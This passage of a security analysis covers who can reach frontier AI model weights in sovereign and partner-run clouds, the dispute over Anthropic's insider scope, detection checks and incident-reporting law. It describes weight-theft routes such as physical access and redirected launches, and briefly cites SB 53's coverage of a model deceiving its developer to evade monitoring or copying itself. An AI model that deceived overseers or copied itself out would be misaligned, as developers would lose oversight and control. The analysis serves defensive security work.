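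In this type of region, Google Cloud gives the local partner exclusive control of logins, permissions and the keys that all the others depend on. Google's ordinary operators have no direct access. The partner combines logs from its own security systems with logs from Google's software and searches them for anomalies. A checkpoint called the boundary proxy controls traffic between Google and the region, and the partner reviews and approves what passes in either direction. If Google wanted logs to trace a fault, it would presumably have to get them through this checkpoint.

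Software updates from Google go first to a quarantine environment that holds no customer data. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS takes each program apart automatically, checks it against security criteria and compares its behaviour with the previous version's. After these checks, S3NS decides whether to install the update for customers.

About five million system components change each year, or nearly 14,000 a day, so a company of about 200 people must leave almost all the checking to software. The software should have a good chance of catching a program that suddenly connects to a new address, but a small change to a program that already reads and sends large files would be harder to spot.

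S3NS can also read Google's source code. Google Cloud says that local operators build every component from source, whereas Thales describes opening finished programs. Both could be true of different stages, but a developer should ask whether S3NS builds what it installs from source, because that makes it much harder for someone at Google to hide a change between the code S3NS reviewed and the program it installs.

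The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, approved PREMI3NS in December 2025 under its SecNumCloud scheme, which has 276 requirements. The scheme includes annual audits and a full review every three years, so outsiders examine PREMI3NS much more regularly than they have examined AWS's Nitro design.

Thales and Google also have a German region in preview, and in May they aimed to open it fully by the end of 2026 (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2026). Customers can use the French and German regions as backups for each other. A developer that backed up a model this way would have a second full copy of its weights in another country.

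Microsoft has similar partners in Europe. Bleu, a joint venture between Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud in France, and the software company SAP does so in Germany through Delos Cloud. A developer would need to ask Bleu and Delos Cloud about administrator rights, logs and updates, because a cloud labelled "sovereign" doesn't necessarily have the same controls as S3NS.

### AWS's European region

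AWS runs its European Sovereign Cloud itself through a legally separate unit, while partners run its Chinese regions. cloudonaut's field report *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)* describes a single region in Brandenburg, Germany, with its own systems for identities, internet names and digital certificates. According to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*, all the infrastructure and operations are in the EU, and AWS designed the region to work independently of its other regions.

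Amazon therefore keeps the administrator rights and logs, and it writes the software updates. AWS can set rules about what its American staff may see, but no outside company enforces them. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that the region is also getting Mantle, AWS's inference system without staff logins. A developer whose model ran there would be in much the same position as on Bedrock elsewhere, though different AWS employees might be able to copy the model.

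### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft met a national rule in a different way. In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed that the company had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Those systems held highly sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

The department allows only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle such data. Indy Crowley, then a senior programme manager at Microsoft, told ProPublica that officials had raised the idea of hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud. Microsoft considered this too expensive and instead used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands for foreign engineers.

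An engineer in China would open a ticket, and an escort in the United States would accept it. The two then met on a Microsoft Teams call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall or installing a fix, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system, often with little inspection.

The escorts had permission to use the system but often didn't understand the commands. Insight Global, a contractor, advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

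Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, conceded that an escort would not know if a script named something like "fix servers" did something harmful. But he argued that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that escorting at least provided "a recording and a witness". US government guidance on maintenance in restricted offices already called for technically qualified escorts, which suggests the weakness was foreseeable.

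The escorts were confused deputies, much like the compiler in Hardy's account, because they couldn't judge whether the instructions they carried out were safe.

ProPublica's reports concern government data and don't establish that any escorted engineer stole anything. If a provider used this arrangement to maintain servers holding model weights, the video call would offer some protection, because an engineer can't copy a terabyte of data by watching a screen. A thief would have to get the escort to run a command that sent the file elsewhere. The recording would include that command, but it would look like maintenance by an approved person, so the copying would go unrecognised.

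### Microsoft's reply and the Pentagon's response

Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts received training in protecting sensitive data. It also pointed to automated code reviews and to Lockbox, an internal process in which an employee in the United States reviews requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he had helped develop the system, cited audit logs as another safeguard and called the remaining risk minimal.

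Some of the people involved had raised concerns for years. One escort repeatedly warned Microsoft about the skills gap. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. An inspector general referred the complaint to managers at the department's IT agency and closed the case. When ProPublica later asked that agency about digital escorts, its spokesman at first couldn't find anyone who had heard of them.

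Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan Microsoft submitted in February 2025. The plan describes "escorted access" for staff who haven't passed background checks, but it doesn't mention China or foreign engineers, or that the escorts might be contractors. Microsoft had hired and paid the outside assessor, Kratos, as is normal under the federal approval scheme. Kratos strongly denied that payment affected its findings.

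Developers rely on similar documents for the layers they can't see. An auditor can correctly confirm that every unscreened person has an escort but leave out where those people work and whether the escort understands what they are doing. Developers should therefore ask who does the maintenance, in which country and for which employer.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems in July 2025. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft over a "breach of trust", ProPublica reported. He also ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into the China-based engineers, including whether they had put anything in the code.

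New rules followed in September. According to ProPublica, they bar the use of staff from adversarial countries and require escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they give access to. Logs must identify both the escort and the person escorted, and record the country of origin, the commands and any changed settings. The same logging rule would be sensible for weights, because an investigator could see who had asked for a command as well as who had typed it. That information is often missing when a service identity reads a file.

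The ban became law in December 2025. It covers people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and applies to "direct or indirect" access, so passing commands through an escort no longer gets around it. The law also requires regular briefings to Congress. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked that month about the progress of the investigation and the audit.

Engineers from other countries may still work under escort. In August 2025 the department said it might accept this for infrastructure support if the engineers could only view the systems.

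| Arrangement | Who administers the machines | Who keeps the logs | Whether the parent company can read them | How updates enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure and AWS in China | 21Vianet; Sinnet and NWCD | Probably the local operator | Unclear | From Microsoft or AWS, with unclear local checks |
| S3NS | S3NS | S3NS, with Thales also monitoring | Not directly | Through S3NS's quarantine |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's staff in the EU | AWS | Unclear, but no outside company could stop it | From AWS |
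| Digital escorts | Microsoft, with escorts entering commands | Microsoft | Yes | Foreign engineers supply them and escorts install them |

### Which closed models run in these regions

As in the ordinary clouds, an announcement that a model is "available" in a region doesn't settle where its weights are.

The strongest evidence that a walled-off region has held an outside developer's closed weights comes from the US government's classified systems. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) announced in November 2025 that the AWS Secret - East Region had Bedrock, with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so Bedrock very likely could not send prompts to Anthropic's own servers, and the weights were almost certainly on AWS's machines.

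Anthropic can't enter Bedrock's accounts in an ordinary region either, but secrecy could make a theft from this one harder to investigate. If AWS suspected that someone had copied the model, the logs might be classified, and AWS could then discuss them only with Anthropic employees who had the right clearance.

Google has put closed weights in another company's data centres. Cirrascale, a neocloud, offers Gemini there through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud for use outside Google's sites, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). Google develops the model and supplies the cloud technology, so it can design the protections around its own weights, but the machines are on Cirrascale's premises. Attestation would be an obvious safeguard.

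In September 2025, OpenAI and SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector, which they planned to launch in 2026. According to SAP (2025), the service would run on Delos Cloud, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Delos Cloud would run on Azure. It isn't clear whether the service has launched.

It is also uncertain where OpenAI's weights would be. An application on Delos could send prompts to a model on OpenAI's or Microsoft's ordinary servers. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise of sovereignty, so the model seems more likely to run inside Delos. If so, OpenAI would have to rely on Delos for evidence about access to the machines, and perhaps on Microsoft for help interpreting it.

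S3NS planned to add Google's AI platform in the second half of 2026, with only open models at first. Patience asked about Gemini and learned that it would come later. Until Gemini is added, a thief who copied a model from S3NS's catalogue would get weights that anyone can download, though customers may also run their own private models there.

The models AWS announced for its European region are Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. Nova 2 Lite is closed, but Amazon both developed it and hosts it, so there is no outside developer to notify of a theft. In the region's documentation, AWS's *Data retention* uses Claude Fable 5 as an example. That isn't enough to conclude that Claude runs there, because a notice on the same page warns that services may vary by region.

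| Region or site | Closed model | Whose machines or premises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Secret - East | Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 | AWS's | Announced as available in November 2025 |
| Cirrascale's data centres | Gemini | Cirrascale's premises | Announced as available in April 2026 |
| Delos Cloud | OpenAI's models | Probably Delos's, if the models run there | Planned for 2026 |
| S3NS | Gemini | S3NS's, if it runs there | Promised, without a date |
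| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Nova 2 Lite | AWS's | Announced |

Closed frontier weights therefore seem rare in partner-operated regions so far. No such model appears in the general descriptions of the Chinese regions either.

### Whether another company makes a theft easier to notice

A partner adds administrators, any of whom might copy the weights or lose a password. The more serious problem is that the knowledge needed to recognise a theft is split among three companies. Suppose a program in a partner-operated region reads a weights file at three in the morning. The partner has the log entry. The parent provider wrote the program and knows whether it should behave that way, but can't see the log. The developer knows what the file is worth but may not hear about the read.

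The case for a partner is that it removes the many potential insiders among the parent's staff and adds an observer with no reason to protect the parent's reputation. On Bedrock, only AWS reviews an update that might secretly send weights out, while at S3NS a second company also examines it.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose each company independently has a 60% chance of doing its part well. If both check the same update and either can catch a malicious change, they miss it only when both fail, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. If each holds half the evidence about a suspicious read and both have to act on it, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A partner therefore helps most where it repeats the parent's checks, and it can make things worse where the two companies split them.

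The boundary proxy is a good check on traffic between Google and the region, because a file of several terabytes on its way to Google would be hard to miss. But weights sent out over a customer's ordinary internet connection might never pass through the proxy, and the partner would have to notice the copy some other way.

Separation also limits the damage from flaws in the parent's main cloud. The actor tokens that let Mollema into almost every Microsoft tenant probably didn't work across the boundary with Microsoft's national clouds. But a partner that inspects every update may install security fixes later. S3NS once took about six months to offer a new service after Google delivered it, and now expects to take about one month. It may well install urgent fixes much faster, but Microsoft made the worst cross-tenant flaws unexploitable within days, and a partner-operated region would need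 to match that speed.

The partner's country matters too. Bada (2026), in *« Nous devons respecter les lois américaines »*, reported that Google's head of sovereign cloud offers acknowledged to European customers that the company remains subject to US law. S3NS, the alternative that Thales operates, would cost 15 to 20% more. Its managers say they would reject an American demand for data and that Google has no technical means of reaching the data alone. This would close the gap that secret orders leave in Google's Access Transparency.

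A partner-operated region is still exposed to legal demands, because the partner has to obey its own government. This could be a strong reason for an American developer to keep its weights out of China. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that a Chinese company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces. If such a request were secret, the American provider and the developer might not learn of it.

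A developer that does use a partner could try to combine the divided evidence. The parent could give the partner a list of the programs that normally read the weights, and the partner could compare the list with the actual reads and send both to the developer. The parent's staff would not have to enter the region, but all three companies would have to agree to the arrangement before anything went wrong.

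## Physical access by the provider: the dispute over Anthropic's security policy

A provider's rules on staff access protect a developer only as long as the provider's managers want to enforce them. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order a team to take Claude's weights from that company's data centres. He also argued that Anthropic had publicly committed to being secure against this.

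The commitment was in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026. The policy required the ASL-3 Security Standard for models above certain capability levels. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it had to delete the weights.

### Habryka's argument

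Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The policy commits Anthropic to being highly protected against a list of attackers that includes "corporate espionage teams". Such teams could work for the companies that host its models.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep Claude's weights in many of their ordinary data centres.
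3. A senior executive at one of them could give a team physical access to the machines and have staff alter the access records. The executive could also have a new server launch redirected to a machine the team controls.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a running machine "without too much difficulty".
5. Anthropic is therefore not protected against an attacker on its own list, and isn't meeting its commitment.

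Neither of Anthropic's defenders objected to the first step on the ground that the policy might exclude a provider like Google. The policy excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks using zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Habryka had already argued that a provider wouldn't need a zero-day to enter its own building, and that a list including Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to ten. But the clause excludes groups for their capabilities, whatever method they use. Google employs some of the world's best finders of zero-days, so on a literal reading the exclusion could well apply to it.

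Habryka inferred the second step from the number of cloud regions that offer Claude. The inference is reasonable for Amazon Bedrock, where AWS holds the model in its own accounts. It is weaker for Microsoft, which had announced its Claude service that same day, because a provider can sell access to a model and pass the prompts to servers the developer runs. Even then, those servers are usually in a building that belongs to another company.

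The fourth step is plausible because the weights have to be readable while the model runs. NVIDIA doesn't claim that its confidential mode withstands physical attack, and NCC Group left physical security out of its review of AWS's Nitro design. A thief in the building could also bypass Anthropic's bandwidth limit by carrying the data out on a drive. But "without too much difficulty" may be too strong. An accelerator's memory is in the same package as its processor, which makes it much harder to tap than the plug-in memory of an ordinary server. A large model is also spread over many accelerators.

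In a postscript, Habryka guessed that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies', so more attackers could now reach the weights, though he was "really not confident" of this. The US government's review of the 2023 email intrusion found Microsoft's security culture inadequate, but that intrusion involved a stolen key and a compromised account, so it provides little evidence about the physical security of Microsoft's data centres.

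### The replies from Clinton and Karnofsky

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 change to the policy dealt with the concern.

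Anthropic described that change as a minor revision to a footnote. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 was meant to stop. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic made the change the same month it put ASL-3 into effect.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic too, also answered at first that the theft Habryka described was out of scope. He added that he didn't think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. His main concern for models of that generation was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic thieves would contain that threat.

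After further questions, Karnofsky gave a narrower account. He thought the policy excluded people with authorised access to the weights. He considered it in scope to defend against a partner's employees who could physically reach the machines but weren't authorised to handle the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such employees, but he said that this judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

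This answer gives up part of the original defence. If a data-centre technician is in scope, Anthropic can't rely on the footnote and needs controls that would stop the technician. Clinton and Karnofsky both said or implied that such controls exist, but neither described them. Habryka thought they were unlikely to be good enough. Anthropic has a fair reason to keep the details secret, since they would help an attacker, but without them outsiders can't check its claims.

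### Who counts as an insider

The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to the systems that handle the weights, or who can request temporary access. It doesn't specify the insider's employer.

Habryka took insiders to be Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors. He argued that under a broader definition, Anthropic could hand unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company, who would then count as an insider whose theft the policy didn't cover. He had asked between 5 and 15 people and several AI models, and reported that they agreed with him.

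Karnofsky found a definition of "insider" from the US agency CISA that he thought supported his reading. It covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources. Karnofsky argued that this is a natural category, because such people are hard to defend against, no matter who employs them, and a company has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them.

The policy's text favours Habryka. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers. The explanation of the change, which Anthropic reprints in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also refers to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Karnofsky conceded that he didn't know, "even after asking around", why the footnote mentioned access to systems when he understood it to mean authorised access to weights.

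The two readings differ over these people:

| Person | In scope for Habryka? | In scope for Karnofsky? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee with no access to systems holding weights | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic employee authorised to handle the weights | No | No |
| Partner's employee authorised to handle the weights | Yes | No |
| Partner's technician with physical access only | Yes | Yes |
| Partner's executive who orders a theft | Yes | Unclear; he first said no |

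They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the partners with access to the machines. He and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He also said that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders in the group. After the clarification, Habryka lowered his estimate to hundreds, perhaps only tens, of people with both a motive and an opportunity.

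All of these are estimates, and nobody published a list or a count. The first two differ by a factor of 20 to 60, largely because they count different things. Thousands of people may be able to walk up to a server, but far fewer have permission to handle the file on it. The larger group matters more for detecting a theft, because someone without permission who reads the memory directly would never use the accounts that Anthropic monitors.

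Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. He didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and had long thought its security commitments were unrealistically ambitious. He objected because he thought a public commitment should mean what readers take it to mean. He estimated a 75% chance that a neutral third party would accept his interpretation.

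### Whether a provider would try it

Habryka guessed there was a 50% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He compared the likely scandal to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was enormous but still happened.

These figures are one person's guesses, and the 6% includes failed attempts. Karnofsky thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. The providers also have a lot to lose. Each would lose hosting customers if it stole from one of them, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. But Google and Microsoft also develop models that compete with Claude.

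The year covered by Habryka's 6% estimate ended in November 2026. If Anthropic detected nothing in that time, that would be only modest evidence that nothing happened. For example, if any attempt would have succeeded and Anthropic had a 30% chance of detecting it, a year without a detection would lower the estimate only to 4.3%.

### Checking doors, cameras and machine locations

Habryka doubted that Anthropic had camera feeds or tamper-proof entry logs from its partners' data centres. He argued that even if it did, it could do little to confirm where the machines were, what the cameras covered or whether the logs were accurate. He seems largely right, though location records, camera feeds and entry logs have different weaknesses.

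A developer could ask to receive a copy of each door record as soon as someone uses a badge. If the provider later edited its own log, the two copies would no longer match. But this wouldn't reveal someone entering without being recorded, perhaps because a guard held the door open or a manager had the reader switched off for repairs.

**Cameras** have a similar problem. Live video may show a technician opening a server, but a data centre contains thousands of servers that look alike, and the developer normally relies on the provider to tell it which ones run the model. The developer could install its own cameras and locks around a fenced-off group of servers. That would provide much better evidence, but it is practical only where the developer rents whole racks, not on a service like Bedrock, where the provider decides which machines run the model.

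The developer can roughly check a machine's location by timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that answers a message within 1 millisecond can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. This could show that the machine is near the right city, but not that it is in the right building. Placing it within 1 kilometre would require a reply in about 10 microseconds, which leaves very little time for the network equipment and the machine to handle the message. The developer would also need trusted equipment nearby.

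Unannounced visits would help more. Inspectors chosen by the developer could check serial numbers against its records and put seals on the servers. But the provider would have to let them in, and they would detect tampering between visits only if it had broken a seal.

The developer's own software can note when a server stops responding, which gives the developer one record that the provider doesn't write. Someone who opened a server would often have to take it out of service first, and the developer could compare that interruption with the provider's repair log. But servers in large clusters fail every day, so a false repair entry could easily go unnoticed.

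Redirecting a launch, as Habryka imagined, might cause no interruption. If the team's machine also answered prompts correctly, the developer would see one launch, one read of the weights and one working server. Matching reads to launches is a good way to find a hijacked service identity, but it would not reveal the redirection because the read would match the launch.

These checks work better against a lone technician, who can't rewrite the provider's records or dismiss its security staff. If the technician evaded both, neither company would notice the copy. An executive could override more of the controls but would need more people to keep quiet. If a theft required ten people, and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is about 40%. The real figures are unknown, and a report might come long after the copy. Still, a whistleblower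 may well be a better safeguard against executives than any record their company supplies.

### What attested hardware would change

Attestation, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe in their paper on confidential inference, would close one of Habryka's two routes. If the developer controlled the key service, a launch redirected to an unapproved machine would fail, and the refused request would appear in a log outside the provider's control. Attestation would protect less against direct physical access, because an approved machine still has to decrypt the weights, and someone at the machine may be able to attack the hardware that signs the attestation. Habryka took the paper as a sign that the data centres Anthropic uses don't yet follow all of the paper's recommendations. That is possible, but a company can recommend a design it already partly uses.

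### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for this kind of protection comes from RAND, an American research institute, which wanted to give AI developers and policymakers a common vocabulary. Its 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels based on which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
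| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations |

Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to confuse with SL3, but the two treat insider risk, the point in dispute, differently. Reducing that risk is a main goal of SL3, while ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the most access from the threats it covers.

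RAND's report doesn't make clear who counts as an insider either. During the argument with Habryka, one participant pointed out that the report gives company employees as an example of insiders, which implies that there are other kinds. Another replied that almost everywhere else the report mentions only employees.

A team stealing weights on the orders of a provider's executive would have an insider's access, which belongs at SL3, but it could also have the money and expertise of an attacker at SL4. A developer that wanted protection against its own provider would probably have to aim for at least SL4.

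### Anthropic's policy since version 3

Karnofsky said the argument had added to his doubts about putting so much detail in the policy, and that he would push for the next version to clarify or revise this part. Version 3, a complete rewrite, followed in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry and can't promise to do alone. Anthropic explains that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

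Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections. Security roughly in line with SL4 appears only among the policy's recommendations for the industry, for models that could replace rare experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons or could automate AI research. Habryka's accusation of a breach therefore matters much less now, because Anthropic has replaced the rule he accused it of breaking, but the weights are just as exposed to the companies that host them as before.

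In one of its new recommendations, Anthropic suggests that developers covered by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, the recommended standard wouldn't cover theft by one of their executives. That might be sensible if the regime had inspectors and penalties, but no such regime exists yet.

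The policy also requires Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees it, to review major contracts such as deployment partnerships. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The outside party doesn't judge results, so it could confirm that the officer reviewed a hosting contract without establishing whether the host could copy the model.

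Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) kept corporate espionage in scope and listed physical attacks and compromised cloud infrastructure among the six kinds of attack it considers. It defined sophisticated insiders in almost the same words as the old footnote, again without stating who employs them. Three months after the argument, Anthropic had still not adopted even the mildest of Habryka's suggestions in its stated threat model.

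### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers weight security in an appendix and also lists it among the measures that could block harmful actions by Anthropic's own models. According to ai.rud.is, the appendix keeps the same scope, which includes corporate espionage but excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gave two other reasons why protecting weights will get harder, besides the uneven security of its computing providers. Models improve faster than defences, and stealing weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic restricts easier ways to obtain its models' abilities, such as training a rival model on Claude's answers. This added incentive weakens Karnofsky's argument that providers have little motive to steal weights, though he had limited that argument to models of roughly that time.

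In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi criticised Anthropic for still excluding states even though it had disclosed an internal model more capable than any it had released. Anthropic doesn't plan to sell access to that model, so it has no reason to give a copy to a service like Bedrock. But it might run the model on rented machines, and the building's owner would then have the physical access that worried Habryka.

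An incident in the report also shows how people at an outside company can misuse partial access. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key that let them send prompts to Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They could reach that model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. As with the flaws in Microsoft's cloud, the response was fast only when measured from the time the company found out.

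### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers have also tied security to what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires a "High" standard of security for models that reach its High level of capability. Its examples of suitable measures include layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. For the level above, Critical, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. The reasoning is similar to that behind version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

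The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's levels directly, recommending SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind argues that such measures do much less good if only one developer adopts them.

Neither framework settles whether a host's executives count as attackers. The question is less pressing for Google DeepMind, because its parent company owns most of the data centres where its models run. A Google technician who stole Gemini would clearly be an insider, and Google could investigate using its own door records. OpenAI is in a similar position to Anthropic, since Microsoft and AWS both host its models and develop their own.

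## Who must tell whom: incident reporting under EU and California rules

If only the cloud provider has a record of somebody copying a model, the developer won't find out unless the provider tells it. EU and California rules on reporting stolen model weights put the duty on the developer, which may not know about the theft. Any duty on the provider to report it has to come from its contract or from general cybersecurity law.

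### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to report serious incidents. The Act calls these companies "providers". They can meet the duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or show compliance in another way. The chairs who led the Code's drafting say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

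*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model to the Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The code expressly includes "exfiltration" of weights, which it defines as unauthorised access to the weights or transfer of them from secure storage. A breach would therefore count even if the intruder opened the file without taking it and nobody was harmed.

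The five-day rule also applies if the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model is linked to the breach. Read literally, this requires that a breach has happened and allows doubt only about the link. But the Code is meant to be interpreted by its purpose, so a well-founded suspicion of theft is probably enough.

The first report can be incomplete, as long as the developer records what it doesn't yet know. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can resolve an incident without getting the stolen copy back, because it has to rectify the harm only "if possible". The final report must describe the model's outputs that led to the incident. A theft from storage may involve no outputs, which suggests that the rules were written mainly for harmful model behavior.

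### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a much higher threshold for reporting. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, unauthorised access to or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

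The 24-hour rule doesn't seem to lower the threshold for reporting, because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If a criminal group copied a model and threatened the next day to use it in an attack, the developer would have no clear duty under SB 53 to report the theft until the group caused harm. The law also covers incidents that cause more than $1 billion in property damage, but the damage has to come from something the model does, such as a cyberattack without human oversight, so the value of the stolen weights wouldn't count.

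Under SB 53, a model copying itself might be reportable sooner than a theft by a person. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured.

Because of the injury threshold, developers don't have to report minor security lapses to the state, which is reasonable in a law about public safety. But a report made after an injury comes too late to stop the copying. The developer would also have to connect the injury to its stolen model, which might be running on a machine the developer doesn't know about.

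### Reports that depend on the developer knowing

Under both sets of rules, the reporting deadline starts when the developer itself learns of an incident. A developer that never learns its weights were copied therefore breaks neither set of rules by not reporting it.

Samwald and colleagues do try to bring in outside information, by requiring developers that follow the Code to tell users, companies that build on their models and other third parties how to report incidents. A cloud provider could use such a channel, but the Code doesn't oblige it to. In California, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so a worried engineer at the provider could presumably write to the Office of Emergency Services, though the developer wouldn't necessarily hear about the report.

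### Breach notice in standard cloud contracts

A developer's best chance of a warning is usually its contract with the cloud provider. The large providers promise in their standard terms to report security breaches, but the promises don't all cover the same data.

Microsoft (2025) defines "Customer Data" most broadly, as all data, including software, that a customer provides through Microsoft's online services, so a file of weights should easily qualify. If Microsoft becomes aware of a security breach leading to unauthorised access, it promises to notify the customer promptly, investigate and supply details. It must notify the customer within 72 hours, according to a passage quoted in The Language Firm's *The Vendor Language Brief*.

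Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* makes a similar promise but doesn't set a number of hours. The notice has to describe the affected resources, what Google is doing about the breach and what the customer should do. Weights are probably covered too, since an earlier version of the terms, Google's *Data Processing and Security Terms (Customers)*, covered any data a customer provided through its account unless the main contract defined it differently. But Google doesn't have to examine the data to see whether special legal requirements apply, so it may not realise that a storage volume holds a frontier model.

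In its terms for the European Sovereign Cloud, AWS (2025) promises notice only for "Customer Data", which in those terms means personal data. Weights would fall outside this unless someone could show that the model had memorised personal details and so counted as personal data. The developer might also get a notice if the thief had read a volume that held users' chat logs as well as the model.

AWS promises in its general customer agreement to take reasonable measures to help secure all of a customer's content. In the security and privacy clauses, it promises to notify customers of government orders where the law allows, but not of breaches. AWS also excludes liability for the value of the content and generally caps damages at what the customer paid for the relevant service over the previous 12 months. At an illustrative $25 per terabyte a month, storing a 2.8-terabyte model costs $840 a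 year, so damages for a claim arising from the storage service alone could be capped at that amount.

| Standard terms | Data covered by breach notice | Do weights count? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | All data the customer provides through online services | Very probably | Promptly, and within 72 hours |
| Google Cloud | The customer's data | Probably | Promptly |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Personal data the customer uploads | Probably not | Without undue delay |

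A frontier developer almost certainly negotiates its own terms. It would need to if the weights are in the provider's account, as they are on AWS Bedrock, because the standard definitions may not apply there.

In all three sets of terms, the provider promises to report a breach that led to access, but not a suspected one. Microsoft requires more of its customers, who must promptly tell it about any "possible misuse" of their accounts. An unexplained read is hard to classify under these terms because the data was accessed, but possibly only by a forgotten backup job.

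### NIS2

NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, applies directly to cloud providers. A provider must send an early warning to a national authority or incident response team within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report about a month later, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

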